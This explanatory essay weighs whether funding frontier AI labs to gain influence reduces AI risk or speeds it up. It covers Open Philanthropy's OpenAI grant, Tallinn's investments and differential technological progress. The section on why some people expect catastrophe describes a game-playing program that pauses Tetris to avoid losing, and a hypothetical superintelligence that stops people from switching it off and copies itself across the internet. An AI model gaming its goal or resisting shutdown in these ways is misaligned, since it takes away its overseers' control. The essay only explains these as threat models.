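# Funding AI labs to gain political access: can it reduce AI risk, or does it speed up the danger?

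## The strategy, the objection and the main cases

Since about 2010, several investors and philanthropists who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity have funded companies that build it, the best known being DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The funders hoped that a shareholding, a grant or a friendship would give them some influence over how these companies develop AI and, through the companies, over how governments treat it. Critics say the money has mainly hastened the danger.

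The combination seems strange to outsiders and to some people close to the field. For *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs and found that, paradoxically, the people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to create it. A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental campaigners as one "fossil fuel community", in which staff from Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties and a bored campaigner occasionally left to run a coal business. AI was in roughly that state when the post appeared, as DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest developers, also employed two of the biggest safety teams.

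People who work at the labs tend not to see a contradiction. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Metz and colleagues that the technology has huge benefits and that the goal is to reduce its harms, not to stop or pause it. On that view, an AI company with a safety team resembles an aircraft maker that employs engineers to keep its planes from crashing. The comparison depends on engineers being able to learn from a crash, and people who expect an AI catastrophe doubt that anyone would survive to learn from it.

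### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable general AI models, which can handle many kinds of task rather than just one, such as playing chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. Training these models takes a lot of computing power and a small number of sought-after researchers, and both are expensive. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students put themselves up for auction among technology companies. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. According to Metz and colleagues, the arrival of such rich bidders convinced Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that he had no choice but to sell his own company.

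AI labs do two broad kinds of work. Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, for example by building larger models or finding better ways to train them. Safety work is meant to keep AI systems under control and prevent them from causing catastrophic harm. A safety researcher might try to understand what is happening inside a model (interpretability) or get a model to pursue the goals its makers intended (alignment).

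In practice, the line between safety and capabilities research is blurred. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which covers both. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, said on Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that advances in safety almost immediately become advances in capabilities, because anyone who understands a model better can also make it cheaper to run or more powerful. So even a donor who pays only for safety research may end up funding some capabilities work.

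### Why some people expect catastrophe

The fear centres on superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of areas. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 Popular Science profile of Tallinn, explains that programmers give a system a goal and some rules for pursuing it. A powerful enough system may then find ways of reaching the goal that its makers never considered, and some of those ways could be lethal. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might work out that the atoms in human bodies would serve better as raw material. This AI would be dangerous because it had a badly chosen goal and the ability to achieve it, even without malice or a wish to rule.

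The same pattern appeared on a small scale in 2013, when a programmer, Tom Murphy, wrote software that taught itself to play Nintendo games. Faced with certain defeat at Tetris, it pressed pause and left the game frozen. Murphy could switch the machine off. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied whether people could do the same to a superintelligence. A system with an interest in its own survival might stop people from switching it off, and it might already have copied itself thousands of times across the internet. Tallinn compared a superintelligence under human control to someone waking up in a prison built by blind five-year-olds.

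Many people reject this picture or give it little weight. Some critics in the profile thought it was too early to worry about restraining a superintelligence that nobody yet understood. That objection dates from when AI was best known for winning at Go. Others said the subject distracted from existing harms, such as biased algorithms.

Competition adds to the worry for those who have it, because developers in a race each take less care for fear that another will overtake them. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November of that year, says the rewards for advancing capabilities usually come at once and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. If so, these incentives could lead a lab to do too little safety work even if its staff were entirely sincere. An outsider who believed this would have good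 reason to want a say in what the lab does.

### Two kinds of political access

Political access is the ability to be heard by the people who decide. In this debate those people sit in two different places.

Some of them run the labs and decide what to research, how much computing power the safety team gets, and when a model is ready for release. A funder can reach them through a board seat, through voting shares, or by spending time at the lab. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explains a $30 million grant, is unusually specific about this access. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where promising work existed, for close study of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

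A lab can also connect a funder to decision-makers in government. Officials who want to regulate AI need to know how it works, and they can learn this from the labs. A funder with friends in a lab might therefore gain a hearing with ministers or legislators that it could not otherwise get. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that leading labs would probably be essential to shaping policy discussions if very powerful AI seemed close. A post on Astral Codex Ten took the idea further, suggesting that large AI companies might live comfortably with a regulator, as large drug companies do. A rule that let only three big firms research human-level AI, and made them go slowly, could please both the firms and safety campaigners. The post's writer hated this idea on libertarian grounds but was willing to accept it.

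A meeting with government officials counts as this kind of access only if the lab helped bring it about. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, recounts that Musk approached President Obama about the dangers of AI and got a private meeting in May 2015. Musk had already invested in DeepMind, but he was wealthy and famous enough to reach the White House without it.

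Influence over an AI lab does not guarantee influence in government, or the reverse. A director may change whom a lab hires and still be unknown to legislators. A funder who meets ministers at a lab's invitation may have no say over the lab's next model.

### The two causal chains

The case for funding a lab depends on a sequence of steps:

> money → relationship → access → changed decisions → lower risk

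The 2017 grant follows this strategy closely. Open Philanthropy's payment would begin a partnership that came with a board seat, which Karnofsky could use to press for better decisions on safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the money paid for. Every step has to work for the strategy to reduce risk. If a lab's managers listen to their funder and then do what they had already planned, the risk doesn't change.

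The case against starts from the same payment:

> money → faster capabilities, more competition, more recruits → less time for safety work → higher risk

Funding an AI lab could shorten the time that safety researchers have in three ways, any one of which could be enough on its own. The money pays for computing power and staff, so dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner, which critics call acceleration. A new or richer lab also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Finally, there is an endorsement effect. When a respected funder supports a lab, others trust it more, talented people apply to it, and further money follows.

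The strength of the second chain depends on what would have happened without the grant or investment. If another investor would have provided the same sum, the lab would have bought its computers anyway, and the funder has changed little except who has the relationship with the lab. The funder is responsible for much more of the speed-up if no one else would have paid.

One payment sets off both chains, so a funder cannot choose only the good one. Tallinn, at least, considered both. On Manifold he described his strategy as having a voice in a company and displacing investors who do not care about the danger, under the constraint that his money should not speed the company up. In an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had been of two minds about Anthropic, because he thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety but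 also thought "this is proliferation". Philanthropists call this predicament sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad.

The principle of differential technological progress is that protective technologies should advance before dangerous ones, so the order of progress matters as well as its speed. Critics object that funding a frontier lab gets this order wrong because it advances capabilities more than safety.

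### The main cases

The recurring cases in this argument are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both Isaacson and Metz et al. report the sums for DeepMind, and its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists the directorships. Open Philanthropy published the terms of its grant to OpenAI, and Anthropic announced both of its funding rounds.

| Year | Lab | Funder | Sum | Form of support | Role obtained |
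|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | DeepMind | Peter Thiel and his firm, Founders Fund | £1.4 million at first (about $2.25 million) | Shares | Board seat for Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, from February 2011 |
| From 2011 | DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn | No figure given | Shares | Board seat, from December 2011 |
| 2012 | DeepMind | Elon Musk | $5 million | Shares | No board seat |
| 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $30 million over three years | Grant, no shares | Board seat for Holden Karnofsky, with joint oversight of safety and governance |
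| 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and others | $124 million | Shares | No board seat for Tallinn, who argued for Luke Muehlhauser as a director |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Sam Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn and others | $580 million | Shares, in large part non-voting | None announced |

DeepMind raised little by later standards. Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a blogger's reconstruction of the company's share register, puts its rounds at about £2 million in early 2011, £15 million over the following winter and £25 million in 2013. Google bought the company in January 2014. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, citing company filings, reports that Founders Fund by then owned 4.49 million of the 16.4 million shares (about 27%), more than any single founder, and that Musk owned about 3%. It also includes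 a statement from DeepMind that its founders had always kept a majority on the board.

Thiel fits the pattern less well than the others. He had links to the people who feared AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist whose essays also persuaded Tallinn, introduced him to Hassabis, and Thiel's foundation gave $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. But a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* says Thiel backed DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would, and was losing interest by late 2012, when the field had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

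Unlike the other cases, the funding for OpenAI was a grant, so it gave Open Philanthropy the role it negotiated but no ownership stake that could have profited from OpenAI's growth. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, and noted that most of that work was then on advancing the state of the art.

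More than one row includes money from the same fortune. Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first round. Anthropic began as a group of about 15 engineers and scientists, many of them from OpenAI, who wanted tighter controls on the technology. Its second round came mostly from Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Anthropic had around 40 employees when it announced the deal.

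## What funders expected to gain from a lab

People who fund AI companies rarely publish their reasons. Open Philanthropy did so in March 2017 because its grant to OpenAI was large and unusually structured. Jaan Tallinn has given his less formally, in interviews and online comments over several years, and the main reason he gives has changed.

### The terms of the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's $30 million got Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would also oversee its safety and governance work. The oversight role may have been more useful than his vote, because directors vote on budgets and chief executives only a few times a year, and the role would give him a standing reason to ask what the safety researchers were doing and whether they had enough staff.

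Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on the partnership. If Karnofsky had changed nothing, the grant would have missed its main purpose, even if OpenAI had done excellent research with the money.

Open Philanthropy looked for an industry partner that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, disclosed too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident. Any funder who follows this strategy faces a dilemma, because the better a lab is at building the AI the funder fears, the more useful it is to influence and the more dangerous it is to fund.

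When OpenAI launched in 2015, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought a lab might one day need to keep a breakthrough secret to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI later wrote that it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement left. Open Philanthropy expected new disagreements to appear and saw the different starting points as an advantage, because they would give the partners something to discuss. OpenAI changed its position before the grant, so the change is not evidence of what a board seat can achieve.

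### From a board seat to lower risk

Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to increase safety research both inside OpenAI, where Karnofsky could argue for it directly, and elsewhere, by giving the subject legitimacy. In 2017 many AI researchers still regarded catastrophic risk as a subject for science fiction, and a young scientist who chose to work on it might have had trouble finding a good job. If a leading lab hired people to work on safety, the subject would look more respectable and the career less risky.

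A close relationship would also let the funder take part in the policy discussions it expected leading labs to shape. Karnofsky could introduce OpenAI to groups that already studied the risks, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

Some of the expected gains would go to Open Philanthropy itself. Its staff would understand AI research better, get to know leading researchers, and judge better which other grants were worth making. These gains were the most likely, because they didn't depend on OpenAI's managers accepting Karnofsky's suggestions. They are also the hardest to justify at $30 million, since a grantmaker can learn a great deal about a field for less.

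The larger gains depend on facts that can be checked, such as whether OpenAI did more safety work than it would have without Karnofsky there. The effect on legitimacy is harder to trace, because the field was growing for other reasons at the same time.

### Why the grant was so large

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, who had seen it give far less to other groups working on AI risk. Part of its answer was that it would invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. The reasoning is a multiplication:

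> expected benefit = chance that the partnership changes the outcome × value of that change

Open Philanthropy published no figures for either term. If the chance of success was one in a hundred, paying $30 million for it would be like paying $3 billion for certain success, which would be cheap if it prevented human extinction. But the same calculation applies to harm, so a one-in-a-hundred chance that the grant makes a catastrophe more likely counts as much as an equal chance that it prevents one. The argument therefore works only if the grant is more likely to help than to harm, and nobody can measure either chance very precisely.

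Open Philanthropy also gave special weight to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years or even sooner, because a few organisations would then have most of the influence. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be one of them, with far more say over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. If transformative AI came later, a whole field of safety research would have time to grow, and no single grant made in 2017 would matter much.

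That forecast has held up so far. OpenAI is still among the leading labs, and Tallinn said on Manifold in April 2026 that the time left was probably years, not decades. Still, Open Philanthropy could be right about which lab would matter and wrong about whether a director could steer it. Lost time also does the most harm in the early scenario, so both the possible benefit of influencing a lab and the possible harm of speeding up AI are greater.

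Open Philanthropy also wanted flexibility. It found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead and doubted that any particular line of research would turn out to be right. A funder that works closely with a leading lab can wait to see what dangers develop and then respond. A grant for one research project leaves much less room to change course.

Finally, Open Philanthropy was comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had other large sources of income. It disliked providing most of any organisation's budget, since the organisation might come to depend on its money and answer mainly to it. The public might then blame Open Philanthropy for decisions it hadn't made, and nobody else would be there to correct its bad advice. These worries are sensible, but acting on them limits a funder's influence. OpenAI could manage without Open Philanthropy's money or approval, so Karnofsky would have to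 rely more on his board seat and powers of persuasion than on any threat to stop paying.

### The tests for renewal

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. It would ask whether the partnership had led OpenAI to do anything concretely different, or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It would also ask how far it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks, and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, judged by its talent and how likely it was to make progress towards transformative AI.

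Renewal of the grant would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Because of the "and/or," the grant could have passed the review without achieving its main purpose, if OpenAI was a positive force for reasons unrelated to its funder. Only tangible help from the partnership would show that the money had led to access and that the access had changed decisions.

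None of the review's questions were about whether the grant had brought dangerous capabilities closer. Faster progress would even have counted in OpenAI's favor, as a sign that it was still a leading group. A funder who believed that a few extra months of safety research could be decisive would have wanted an estimate of the time lost as well as the influence gained.

### Tallinn's voice and the money he displaced

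Besides gaining a voice in AI companies, Tallinn wanted his investments to "displace money that doesn't care", as he told Semafor in 2023. By then he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups.

If a lab offers 100 shares at a fixed price and investors want to buy 300, Tallinn can displace a venture capital fund interested only in profit by buying ten. The lab raises the same amount either way, so he has not sped it up, but ten shares now belong to someone who would accept a delayed release. If investors want only 90 shares without him, his ten displace nobody, and the lab has more money to spend on computers. Displacing indifferent investors and avoiding acceleration therefore both depend on whether investors want more shares than the lab is selling. That may differ between DeepMind in 2011 and Anthropic in 2021.

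Even if Tallinn takes a venture fund's place in a crowded funding round, the fund still has its money. If it buys shares in a rival lab instead, one company has a better owner, but the industry has more capital. To justify his investment, Tallinn would have to expect at least some of the fund's money to leave AI, or think that a better owner at one leading lab is worth the extra funding for another.

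His safeguard against speeding up the companies was to remain a small investor. He said on Manifold in 2024 that he was never a major investor, but he led Anthropic's first funding round, which fits that description badly. Staying small also has a drawback, much like the one Open Philanthropy accepted when it chose a lab with other income. When a company has less need for an investor's money, the money does less harm, but the company also has less reason to listen to the investor.

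Tallinn expected his voice to have only modest influence anyway. When Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, asked whether he visited Anthropic to tell its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop, Tallinn replied that he didn't try because it wouldn't work. Back on the show two years later, he said he tried to catalyse good things but did not think he could make a company do something it did not want to do. He could still hope to help people at a lab who already leaned towards caution, and perhaps to give them arguments.

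Tallinn also had some of this access without owning a stake. According to Semafor, he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but ultimately put no money into it. The offer may have helped him get those meetings. Still, he and Amodei knew each other before he invested in Anthropic, so it is harder to credit his later access to Amodei entirely to that investment.

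### Investing in AI and giving away the proceeds

In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". Labs whose leaders worried in private were avoiding public steps that would address the danger. He kept investing through a full-time team, and when critics challenged him in 2025, he gave a different justification. He wrote that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, followed similar policies.

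He supported the policy by arguing that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He also argued that his donations rise and fall with his wealth, and that the world needs them more if AI advances quickly.

The last two premises together amount to a hedge. Shares in AI companies do best when AI moves fast, so a donor who holds them has the most to give when the danger is most urgent. Suppose, for illustration, that slow and fast progress are equally likely and that a donated dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast. The last column is the average of the two cases, with each dollar in the fast case counted as two.

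| What the donor holds | To give if AI is slow | To give if AI is fast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $150 million | $150 million | 225 |
| AI shares | $50 million | $250 million | 275 |
| AI shares that nobody can sell in time | $50 million | nothing | 25 |

The average sum available is $150 million in both of the first two rows, but the AI shares do more good because the money arrives when it is most useful. The third row shows the main practical objection, which is that shares in a private company are hard to sell. If AI moves very fast, the donor may not be able to sell them before the danger arrives, and the hedge would then fail in the one case the donor bought it for.

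Tallinn accepted this point. He wrote in 2025 that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving and that the policy did not work too well if very little time was left. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes about half of his donations, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He gave cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling shares as two of the reasons the grants had not grown more.

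The objection is weaker now than when he answered it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). Early shareholders usually cannot sell until some months after a listing, and the organisations that receive the donations then need time to hire people and do the work. That may still be too slow. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn now expects extinction "in the next few years" if humans do not keep AI under control, and that he wants a halt to training.

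The sums could be very large. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the first day's closing price, their shares were worth a little over $160 billion, so the pledge would be worth about $130 billion. Tallinn guessed on Manifold that the world spends at most $1 billion a year on AI safety, against roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and training. By that estimate, 1% of the founders' pledge would exceed a year of global spending on AI safety.

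However, the founders have promised this money to charity in general, and the early funders may deserve little credit for it. Tallinn believes venture capitalists would have financed Anthropic anyway. If he is right, its founders would probably have become rich and pledged their money without him. The proceeds of his own shares are a better argument for the policy, because a venture fund holding the same shares would probably not have spent the proceeds on AI safety.

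Whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere is an empirical question and matters more to the policy than either of the other premises. If it could not, Tallinn helped bring about the fast progress he was hedging against. He also conceded that critics have a fair point if they judge the rule he follows rather than his single investment. One worried investor may be easy to replace, but the combined money of all those who reason this way may be much harder to replace, and several of them took part in Anthropic's first round. Tallinn answered that when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not look obviously better.

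### Staying on good terms with the labs

In 2022, Scott Alexander, the blogger who compared AI to a "fossil fuel community", answered readers who wondered why the safety movement was not more hostile to AI companies. He made a broader case for keeping what he saw as an alliance between the labs and the people who feared their work, mostly because of the harm he thought a fight would do.

The labs paid their safety teams well and let them study the newest models. Alexander thought these teams did good work. A campaign against the companies might end this arrangement, and safety researchers outside the labs would have trouble replacing the work, since few could afford to train their own frontier model.

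He also worried about AI researchers who did not yet work on safety, most of them students, academics or open-source contributors. He thought they were neutral or mildly favourable towards safety. If the safety movement tried to stop AI research, they might come to see it as a hostile group out to destroy their way of life, the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The movement would then find it harder to recruit people with the skills it needed.

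Good relations also kept temporary agreements possible. Alexander knew of one team trying to get the labs to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis sometimes said that DeepMind might slow down as it approached superintelligence, and other friendly companies might agree to do the same. A public campaign would hurt these companies first, because they were the easiest to shame, and it could let developers who cared less about safety take the lead.

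Even in 2022, people could check much of this, such as whether safety teams got computing power and early access to models, and whether a lab that promised to slow down did so or found a reason to carry on. The claim about researchers' goodwill is more speculative because it depends on how thousands of people would react to a campaign that nobody had yet run.

Alexander's argument also doesn't by itself justify funding the labs. It gives reasons not to attack them, but a philanthropist can stay on friendly terms with a company without buying its shares or paying its general costs. Outsiders could have worked with the labs' safety teams, recruited from the same universities and negotiated over publication rules. To justify a grant or an investment, a funder would have to show that the money bought influence that ordinary cooperation could not.

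## The argument from differential technological progress

A frontier lab spends most of its money on building AI, so a funder would be paying for that too, even if the funding brought influence that ordinary cooperation could not provide. Critics object to that spending because of a principle about the order in which technologies should arrive. The principle is older than any of the labs, and its first published version recommended getting superintelligence early.

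### Origins of the principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought that a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do little damage, but not for a nanobot that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could be terminal. But people do have some power over how fast technologies develop and in what order. Bostrom therefore advised what he called differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

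How dangerous an invention is can depend on what was developed before it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of ballistic missiles, which would threaten a country less if it already had an effective missile shield. He also points out that some dangers may be so hard to defend against that no order of development helps, in which case the only protection is not to pursue that branch of science.

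Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to promote. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence that arrived early could reduce other risks. For instance, it could shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and a working defence against them, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People who now cite his principle against AI labs disagree with how he applied it to superintelligence. They think superintelligence is the most dangerous technology on the list, and that extra years of preparation would make it less dangerous.

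Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn later wanted as a director of Anthropic, moved the principle towards that position in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They wrote of differential intellectual progress, which covers philosophy and basic science as well as technology. Applying it to AI, they argued that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. For them, protection was largely knowledge about the dangerous machine itself, which is harder to advance on its own than the separate products, such as vaccines, in most of Bostrom's examples.

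In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as a situation does, so a world without asteroid defences accumulates risk every year. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends when the transition is over. Moving faster reduces a state risk by shortening the exposure, but it affects a step risk mainly by changing how well prepared people are for the transition.

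Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommended considering a whole portfolio of technologies and changing their relative timing. They also described how one technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending against its effects, or replacing it, as low-emission energy replaces coal. For AI, their advice would favour alignment methods, better computer security, and narrow systems that do a useful job without general abilities. General support for a frontier lab fits this approach poorly because it funds the protective and dangerous technologies together.

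### The argument in premises

Critics seldom write the objection out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk from advanced AI depends partly on how much protective work people have finished when dangerous capabilities arrive.
2. Earlier arrival leaves less of that work finished, unless the work speeds up enough to compensate.
3. Money for a frontier lab brings dangerous capabilities forward and does not speed up protective work enough to compensate.
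4. The funder's influence does not lower the risk by as much as the lost preparation raises it.
5. Therefore, funding a frontier lab raises the risk from advanced AI.

The principle supplies only the first two premises. The third is about how labs spend money, and it also requires that the money would not have come from someone else. Staffing gives some evidence of how labs spend. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post by Leopold Aschenbrenner, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 employees. If OpenAI had divided a grant in the same proportion, less than two cents of each dollar would have gone to that team. This underestimates the share for safety, because OpenAI had other people working on it, but no plausible correction would bring that share near half.

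The fourth premise contradicts the funder's case, so someone who thinks a board seat can prevent a catastrophe can reject it, accept the other premises, and still make the grant. The principle therefore cannot refute the strategy by itself. But if the influence has to make up for lost time, the funder must show that the grant would bring enough influence to do so.

Critics also don't need to believe that anyone can stop AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists many ways to slow it, the mildest of which is to avoid actively advancing it, for example by not giving it millions of dollars. She also doubts Bostrom's starting point, because the world has held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear energy, fracking and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills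 about 500,000 people a year. If restraint is that common, declining to fund a lab looks less futile than it did in 2002.

### A model of lost preparation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when the earlier arrival of dangerous capability does harm. If the capability arrives in 10 years and safety knowledge grows by 5 units a year, there will be 50 units by then.

If everything speeds up by 10%, dangerous capability arrives after about 9.1 years, but safety knowledge grows by 5.5 units a year, so it still reaches 50 units by then. This matches Bostrom's 2002 remark that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security.

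However, some protection takes calendar time. A legislature may need years to pass a law, a new regulator has to hire and train inspectors, and companies learn from incidents only after the incidents happen. Suppose 2 of the 5 yearly units are of this kind, and only the other 3 come from research that money can speed up. Then:

> units on arrival = 10 ÷ (1 + c) × [3 × (1 + s) + 2]

Here *c* is the speed-up of capabilities and *s* is the speed-up of safety research, so 10% is 0.1.

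| Capabilities | Safety research | Laws and institutions | Units on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | No change | 50 |
| 10% faster | 10% faster | 10% faster | 50 |
| 10% faster | No change | No change | 45.5 |
| 10% faster | 5% faster | No change | 46.8 |
| 10% faster | 10% faster | No change | 48.2 |
| 10% faster | 12% faster | No change | 48.7 |
| 10% faster | 17% faster | No change | About 50 |

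In this model, a grant that speeds up capabilities more than safety research leaves the world least prepared. But even a grant that speeds up safety research slightly more, by 12% against 10% for capabilities, leaves the world less prepared than no grant would. To avoid this, the speedup in safety research has to be at least five-thirds of the speedup in capabilities, because safety research also has to make up for the preparation that laws and institutions had no time to produce.

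Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point more starkly in 2022. In *A note about differential technological development*, he rejected the common defence that a project is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He distinguished parallel research, which more people can finish sooner, from serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. He wrote that if human-level AI is 26 years away, losing 2 of those years could be fatal even if the world gets 900 years' worth of parallel research in exchange. The example assumes that the serial work needs more than 24 years, and Soares said that his real view was more complicated. Still, it shows why he could oppose a grant to a lab even if he agreed with the funder about how much safety research it would buy.

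The part of safety progress that depends on calendar time matters more when the speed-up is large. Google DeepMind's published approach to safety discusses the possibility that AI will do much of the research itself. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah, who works on safety there, says the point of this discussion is that AI-driven safety work could then match AI-driven progress in capabilities. If both kinds of research run five times as fast, dangerous capability arrives in 2 years. Safety research still yields 30 units, but laws and institutions yield 4 instead of 20. The total is therefore 34 units instead of 50, even though safety research has kept pace with capabilities.

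If the world needs only 30 units, it will have enough despite these losses, and if it needs 80, it would fail even without them. Lost preparation changes the outcome only if the requirement is close to what people will have achieved. Nobody knows whether it is, so a critic of the labs should treat each lost unit as a small increase in the chance of failure, not as a certain step towards it. The real changes would also be much smaller, because no single grant would speed up the whole field by 10%.

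### Safety research on better models

The model assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily from the start, which many researchers would reject. Nobody could study how language models flatter or deceive their users until the models were capable of it. Grace reports a common argument that safety work goes best just before dangerous systems appear, in which case the best plan might be to get close to building them, then stop and do the safety work.

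The model can account for this if safety knowledge grows by 2 units a year for eight years, while the available systems are too weak to teach researchers much, and by 17 units a year for the last two. The total is still 50. Cutting a year from the early period now reduces the total by only 2 units, while cutting one from the late period reduces it by 17. If developers reach the late period a year early and stay there for three years instead of two, the total rises to 65.

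The argument for waiting for better models is partly right, but it supports the funders of 2011 more than today's. Money that sped up DeepMind when AI could barely play video games may have taken away little useful research time. Money given now falls in the period when that time is most valuable, by Tallinn's estimate of years rather than decades. The gain from reaching better models early also depends on somebody slowing down afterwards. Hassabis has said that DeepMind might, and a funder could hope to use a board seat to hold a lab to such a plan. A funder who expects no slowdown has to accept less research time in total.

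### Smoother progress

A related defence is that progress now prevents a more dangerous jump later. On this view, if developers hold back a method while chips keep getting cheaper, they build up unused potential, which people in the field call an overhang. When someone eventually applies the method to all those chips, capabilities jump before anyone can adapt. Steady progress uses up the potential as it appears and gives the public some warning. Grace also records the stronger claim that speeding up AI now might make later progress correspondingly slower.

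Paul Christiano used this reasoning in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), where he defended a training method he had helped to invent. He argued that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have come later but more abruptly.

The defence works best when the other ingredients accumulate regardless of what happens in AI. That was roughly true when people bought graphics chips mainly to play games. It is much less true if the world now spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, as Tallinn guesses, because companies spend that money in response to AI's success. A better model today then leads to more data centres next year, and the stock of computing power grows faster instead of being used up. Earlier progress can still give politicians an earlier warning, but it also alerts investors sooner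 to AI's potential.

### A shorter dangerous period

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a more general reason to favour speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They model technology that raises a society's consumption but can also destroy the society. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls. Faster growth can raise the risk in the short run, but it gets society through the dangerous period sooner, and in their model it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

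A simple calculation shows why the result is plausible. If society spends 20 years at a dangerous level of technology, with a 1% risk each year, the total risk is about 18%. Moving through that level twice as fast cuts the time to 10 years and the total risk to just under 10%.

This calculation treats the danger as a state risk. The result changes if haste makes each year more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, the total stays at about 18%. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total rises to about a third. Developers who skip tests to save time would raise the yearly risk. Most people who fear superintelligence also expect the danger to come from the transition, not from living for a long time beside a finished and stable system.

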